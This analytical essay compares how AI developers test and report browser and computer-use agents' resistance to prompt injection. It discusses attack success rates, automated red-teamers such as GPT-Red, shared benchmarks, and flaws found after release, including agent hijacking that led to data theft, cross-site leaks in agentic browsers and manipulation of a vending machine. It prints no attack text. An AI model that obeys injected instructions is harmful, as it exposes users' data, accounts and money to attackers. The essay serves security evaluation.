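VentureBeat warned companies not to apply the 0.5% figure to agents they build on Anthropic's developer interface, because it comes from Anthropic's own products. VentureBeat also said the interface provides none of these safeguards, which seems too strong, since Anthropic's documentation describes automatic classifiers for computer use. The warning is still right, because those classifiers may not match the protection in Chrome.

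A perfect score on injection tests wouldn't show that an agent resists misuse by its own user. Opus 4.8 resisted browser injections better than Opus 4.7, but in a separate test of harmful computer tasks it refused 81.7%, down from 89.3% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that the newer model was more willing to start a task without considering whether its purpose was harmful.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

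In August 2026, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

In a direct attack, which is closer to a jailbreak, the user tries to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI. Indirect attacks arrive through web pages and emails, so their 3.77% rate is the relevant one for a computer-use agent. It is about 75 times the rate for direct attacks.

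Other tests of the same model gave still other results:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors | 0.0% |
| Stronger attacks through search and function calls | 9.0% |
| Direct attacks by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 20.0% |

A developer could truthfully quote any of these numbers as the model's resistance to prompt injection. Even the ranking of the GPT-5.6 models depends on the test. Against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, the smaller Terra and Luna models did slightly better than Sol, failing 3.32% and 2.94% of the time. On the Gray Swan benchmark, they did much worse than Sol, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 30.4% of cases for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

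OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's next flagship model, failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks, down from 3.77% for Sol. Astra failed on 0.01% of direct attacks.

This is a large improvement, but OpenAI again trained the model against the same kind of attacker it used for the test. OpenAI says in its account of GPT-Red that it measured success rates in environments held out from training, so the models are less likely to have memorised the answers. They may still have learned to recognise GPT-Red's style.

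GPT-Red is at least a strong attacker. OpenAI compared it with human red-teamers on a copy of an outside competition, where GPT-Red broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and the humans did so in 13%. The model and scenarios were the same, so the more than sixfold difference came from the choice of attacker, and a low success rate by a weak attacker is little evidence that a model is secure.

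### When a test reaches zero

Anthropic retired its first Chrome test because the attacks no longer worked against its newest models. A test that every model passes can't show which model is more resistant or that the models are safe, since the attacks may just be outdated.

Attacks in the older automated browser test already had a near-zero success rate against Opus 4.8, but the red-teamers' new attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time.

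Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood every attack in the original version of Anthropic's desktop test, so Anthropic and Gray Swan developed a stronger attacker. Against the same model and setting, the new attacker succeeded on 28% of its first attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Anthropic thinks real attacks would succeed less often, because this attacker worked in simplified scenarios where the model always encountered the injection.

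Both companies have dropped other tests for the same reason. OpenAI no longer reports its connector and search tests, and Anthropic stopped using Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, whose attacks came from competitions that targeted earlier models.

Replacing a test makes it harder to compare models over time. On the new browser test, the attack success rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 17.6% for the older Opus 4.5. The red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, so the attacks probably worked better on its close successor than on a model from several versions earlier. The difference in rates is therefore weak evidence about progress in resistance.

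Newer reports of zero successful attacks need the same caution. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with safeguards in 129 browser scenarios, and the technology news site The Decoder then published an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as about 2%, at the 95% confidence level. The red-teamers also hadn't developed the attacks against Opus 5. When Anthropic published the result, it was still setting up a contest in which people would attack that model directly.

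A developer can also lower the attack success rate by using stricter safeguards that interrupt more harmless work. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, false alarms in everyday use fell to a fifteenth of their previous rate. In the older browser test, successful attacks rose from one to three out of 3,890. Most users would probably prefer the updated version despite its higher attack success rate.

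### How independent the benchmarks are

Most of these figures come from developers testing their own products. Developers choose the scenarios, the number of attempts and usually which results to publish. The numbers can still be accurate, but these choices make comparisons between companies unreliable.

VentureBeat compared the spring 2026 disclosures of four companies and found no common standard. Anthropic published results for tool use, coding, desktops and browsers. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors. Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant but gave no rate. Meta had tested its protective software on a public benchmark, where it reduced attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%.

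Anthropic had the highest published attack success rate, 31.5%, but VentureBeat considered this a point in Anthropic's favour. That is reasonable, because a company that tests its model against stronger attackers will report a higher rate than one that reuses old attacks. Buyers who choose the lowest rate will therefore favour the companies with the weakest tests.

A model's published score can change even when the test name stays the same. VentureBeat reported a connector score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 from its original system card, but OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6 lists 1.000 for the same model. The first score means GPT-5.5 failed on almost 4% of attacks, and the second means it failed on none. OpenAI says its comparisons use recent versions of older models, so the scores may differ slightly from those at launch.

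The best shared comparison so far is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which covers coding, tool use and computer use. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes the public competition that led to the benchmark. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios where the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or an unwanted payment, and uses 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models.

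Anthropic published these results for attackers with up to 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the other models ran on public services that may have included some. If anything, this should have put Claude at a disadvantage. But attacks chosen because they work on many models may miss weaknesses specific to one model.

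The benchmark is only partly independent, because its developers include Anthropic and other AI companies as well as UK AISI and the US government's CAISI. The competition paper by Dziemian and colleagues has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both government bodies. Involving competitors makes it harder for one company to design the test in its own favour. OpenAI has also tested GPT-6 Astra with Gray Swan, so buyers may eventually have results for most major models on the same test.

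Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard dated May 2026 for another benchmark, LivePI, lists attack success rates of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are weak evidence because the leaderboard doesn't include how the attacks worked or how many there were. As in Gray Swan's results, though, a Claude model ranks ahead of an OpenAI one.

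### How much risk is acceptable

No success rate is enough to decide whether a company should release an agent. In August 2025, Simon Willison and Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same 11.2% attack success rate.

Willison praised Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks, but said the project "still feels doomed to failure". He wanted completely reliable protection, and he doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the security risks. Anthropic's default settings relied on users to make such decisions by choosing which sites to allow and which actions to approve.

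Anthropic limited access to the extension while improving it. It began with a pilot of 1,000 users and said it wanted an attack success rate much closer to zero before a wider release. In November 2025, after reporting a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. Anthropic said the improvements had informed that decision, though it still considered the remaining risk meaningful. The general release followed in 2026, when almost no attacks in its newer test succeeded.

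Willison's standard makes sense if attackers will find whichever attack still works and use it on everyone. Anthropic warns that one malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. Most people who receive a phishing email ignore it, but agents running the same model may all make the same mistake, and an average success rate doesn't capture this risk.

However, requiring zero risk would rule out almost any agent that reads email, and people accept some risk of fraud when they use email themselves. Anthropic's gradual release also gave it attacks from real use to train against. Gradual release is easier to defend when the attacks that still succeed do little damage, as Anthropic says was true of those against Fable 5. A success rate alone doesn't show the amount of damage, because a leaked inbox and a trivial unwanted click each count as one success.

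A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer victims. If each of 1,000 pilot users had encountered one attack, an 11.2% success rate would have produced 112 successful attacks. At 1.4%, 8,000 users encountering one attack each would produce the same number. Whether the wider releases increased or reduced total harm therefore also depends on how many people use the extension and how often they encounter attacks.

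Anthropic also didn't give a number for "much closer to zero". If it had stated in advance what rate it would accept, on which test and against what kind of attacker, outsiders could have checked whether each wider release met that standard.

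## Weaknesses found after release

Outside researchers got past early safeguards on Claude's computer use and on Operator soon after each product was released. Later discoveries are better documented, and several involved weaknesses that testing the model alone could not have revealed.

### Two software flaws in ChatGPT agent

CAISI used early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system worked, then red-teamed the product that OpenAI released on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) dates the red-teaming to July, so CAISI probably started attacking the live product within two weeks of its launch.

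CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in the software around the model. It first thought that other security measures in the product made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection against an agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in.

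OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. It presumably repaired the software flaws, since retraining a model to resist the injection would normally take longer. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone else had used the flaws before then.

Testing the model and the software separately would not have shown how serious the problem was. A software specialist might have dismissed the two vulnerabilities, as CAISI did at first. A tester who looked only at the model might have found a working injection without learning that it could give an attacker control of the computer. Asking the user to confirm the agent's actions might not have helped, because an attacker who controls the computer may be able to act without the agent.

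CAISI's attack succeeded 50% of the time, even though it had to get past the product's AI-based protections as well as the model. In OpenAI's own two exfiltration tests, which used no safeguards around the model, ChatGPT agent failed 22% and 33% of the time. The rates aren't directly comparable because CAISI tailored its attack to this product, but the difference shows that a model's score may be a poor guide to a determined expert's chances.

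These details come from OpenAI. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms the work in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) but refers readers to the companies for the results. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes to OpenAI's engineers the early view that the flaws were useless, but in OpenAI's account that was CAISI's view. The mistaken version suggests that OpenAI had dismissed a warning.

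In its work on biological misuse, UK AISI also tested the whole product and found configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed these errors. A test of the moderation system alone could miss them, because the content never reaches that system.

CyberScoop reports that government testers found prompt injections that bypassed Claude's protections, as well as a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than just patching them.

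### Automated attacks on Atlas

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, and ITPro reports that security researchers found several serious flaws within days. In December, OpenAI announced that it had found a new class of prompt injection using its own automated attacker. The company responded by giving all Atlas users a retrained model and strengthening the safeguards around it.

OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. Most earlier automated attackers had found simple failures, such as a single unwanted action. This one could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. Such attacks may be harder to detect, because each step can look harmless by itself.

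The discovery started a cycle that OpenAI intends to keep repeating:

1. The automated attacker finds a kind of injection that works against the current agent.
2. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against it.
3. OpenAI studies records of the successful attacks for weaknesses outside the model, and updates the monitors, the model's safety instructions or other parts of the system.
4. OpenAI releases the improvements, and the attacker looks for weaknesses in the new version.

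OpenAI can also start the cycle with techniques it observes in real attacks. Its own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning, but an outsider may still think of an attack that it misses. The cycle can't protect people who are attacked before OpenAI finds the weakness. OpenAI says it is discovering new strategies before they appear in real attacks, though it calls this only "early promise".

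OpenAI did not publish the new attack's success rate before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how well the retraining worked. A different class of attack, which an early version of GPT-Red found, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's account of GPT-Red. Some of those attacks may therefore still have worked even after OpenAI had discovered the class and trained later models.

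Attacks developed in simulation can work on real products. GPT-Red, an automated attacker, practised on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. It achieved all three goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. One vending machine is a small sample, but the result supports OpenAI's use of simulation to find weaknesses in live agents.

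OpenAI says the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees" challenging. A deterministic safeguard, such as software that blocks listed websites, gives the same result every time, whereas a model's response depends on how it interprets the text.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. The centre advised organisations to reduce the risk and limit the damage, because they may never be able to eliminate such attacks. OpenAI is relying heavily on speed. According to Fortune (2025), its security chief, Dane Stuckey, hopes to stay ahead of attackers through automated red teaming, reinforcement learning and rapid responses. Fast fixes shorten the time a weakness can be exploited, but users also need limits on the agent's access to reduce the harm done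 in that time.

### Separation between websites

Browsers have kept websites apart since 1995 through the same-origin policy. If someone has their bank's site and a malicious site open, the policy prevents the malicious site from reading or changing the bank's page. It also separates parts of a single page that come from different sites, such as a news article and the advertisement beside it.

An agent that can read both parts may carry information from one to the other. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents to see whether this could happen. They presented their paper, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), at a workshop in April.

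Four of the agents could read content that a page had embedded from another site. If an injection fooled one of them, the attacker could use it to get around the separation. The researchers demonstrated data theft on ChatGPT Atlas, and found that the other three met the conditions for it:

| Browser agent | Reads embedded content from other sites | Demonstrated data theft | Developer's response |
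|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Declined the report |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Acknowledged it |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | No | No reply |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Declined the report |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | Acknowledged it |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | Acknowledged it |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No reply |

The paper lists Perplexity among the companies that had not replied, but a later University of Washington article says Perplexity declined the report. All the companies had more than 60 days' notice before publication.

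OpenAI declined because the researchers had not shown a complete prompt injection attack. The objection is partly fair, because in the study's basic test of whether agents follow instructions on web pages, the user asked the agent to follow them, which few real users would do. Claude, Gemini and Comet refused even then, so the study doesn't show that an attacker could have stolen data through them.

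But the researchers wanted to know what would happen after an injection succeeded, as some did in OpenAI's own tests. An ordinary browser keeps websites separate even if the user visits a malicious page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that in these four browsers, the separation is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. Resisting 99% of attacks would be impressive in an injection test, but a browser that kept websites separate only 99% of the time would be unacceptable.

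The most worrying case is an advertisement that takes information from the page around it, such as the user's email. A page stealing from something embedded in it is less of a threat because sites with private information usually restrict embedding.

Claude for Chrome carried an additional risk because it could run its own code on the pages it visited. Like Atlas in agent mode, it could also read passwords that appeared on the screen only as dots. The researchers showed how an attacker might use Claude to take actions on another site, but they did this without a working injection.

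Some agents also mixed up information from different sites in their memory. For example, a false phone number from a fake banking site might later reappear as the bank's real number. Better resistance to injected instructions wouldn't prevent this, because it can happen without an injection. To avoid it, an agent would need to keep track of where each fact came from.

The agents with less access were generally safer but could do less. Firefox's agent received only the text of the main page when the user asked for a summary, and it couldn't act on websites. Google restricted its agent less, limiting it to sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner thought this approach was relevant but questioned how the browser decides which sites are related and whether malicious text could influence the choice.

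The results describe products as they were in early 2026. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, and Anthropic has added safeguards to its extension. Still, any agent that works across several sites needs a way to keep each site's information separate.

### What the earlier tests missed

Before a release, testers can try only the attacks they know or can invent, and a much larger group may find others. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the public contest behind Gray Swan's benchmark, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

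The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was less common. A developer with a resistant model therefore learns little by testing it on attacks that worked on weaker models.

More attempts against the model alone won't reveal weaknesses in how components interact. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides an agentic browser into four zones: the chat, the servers that run the model, the websites and the wider internet. Even if each zone works as intended, the agent may move data between them without adequate checks.

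*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) notes that most injection research has focused on individual web pages. The paper therefore uses an automated attacker to test whether agents can be made to carry data between sites.

A safeguard that restricts the software can itself have a software flaw. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the security company Check Point got past ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and could have reached a user's chat history. OpenAI has fixed the problem.

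Some of Operator's testers had used mock websites and emails, which may not reveal problems that arise with real accounts. A mock inbox doesn't contain years of correspondence. Operator could place its unapproved grocery order because the user's credit card was saved on the site, and a mock shop may not have a saved card. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also used their own test pages, so their study can't show how often an agent would encounter such an attack in everyday browsing.

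### Limited previews and who bears the risk

Developers cite gaps in pre-release testing as a reason for limited previews. OpenAI released Operator to a small group because its tests might have missed the worst cases, and Anthropic said its internal tests couldn't reproduce the variety of real browsing. If some problems appear only in real use, a limited preview exposes fewer people to them. OpenAI also argues that stronger protection comes from testing real systems continuously and releasing fixes when they fail.

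The argument for a preview works best for mistakes that ordinary users can notice, such as an unexpected charge, and less well for CAISI's two vulnerabilities, which took specialists to find. Users might not have discovered those even after months of a preview, though a small preview would have exposed fewer people to them. OpenAI could also have asked CAISI to attack a finished version before the launch. A preview therefore isn't a good reason to postpone expert testing.

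The argument also depends on the preview being small, and OpenAI offered ChatGPT agent to three paid plans at launch.

Critics mainly object that users bear the risk while the developer learns. David Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that "browser agents aren't ready for the public", and that even fairly knowledgeable users shouldn't trust them with a browser that holds their credentials. His co-author, Franziska Roesner, blamed competitive pressure for the releases. ITPro reports that analysts at Gartner, a research company, have advised businesses to ban AI browsers.

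Developers can reply that preview users choose to take part and receive warnings. OpenAI puts "Elevated Risk" labels on some features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, and promises to remove each label once it considers the feature safe enough for general use, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026). Labeling the features this way is more honest than presenting them as finished.

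However, a warning doesn't ensure that users understand the risk. After decades of browser security, people are used to visiting almost any website safely, and they may expect the same of an agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also cite earlier research showing that people don't reliably notice warnings. And a user can't consent for other people, such as a colleague who never joined the preview but whose confidential message is in the user's inbox.

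A permission request can shift responsibility to the user, as a 2026 dispute shows. The company Forever Security found weaknesses in the browsers built into five coding assistants, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Anthropic and Microsoft declined its reports because users had already agreed to trust the project folder involved, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever, replied that the tools are unusable without that agreement, so everyone gives it.

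Weizman has the better argument if users must agree before they can do any useful work. Trusting a project enough to open it is also different from agreeing to let it read every file on the computer. Anthropic accepted a report from another security company, Noma Security, that arrived a day after Forever's, so it evidently didn't think the user's agreement answered every such problem.

The case for releasing an agent early is much weaker if the developer is slow to act on what outsiders find. OpenAI fixed the weakness CAISI found in one business day, but three months after reporting a weakness in Codex, Forever had received no reply, and that weakness was still unfixed on 29 October 2026.
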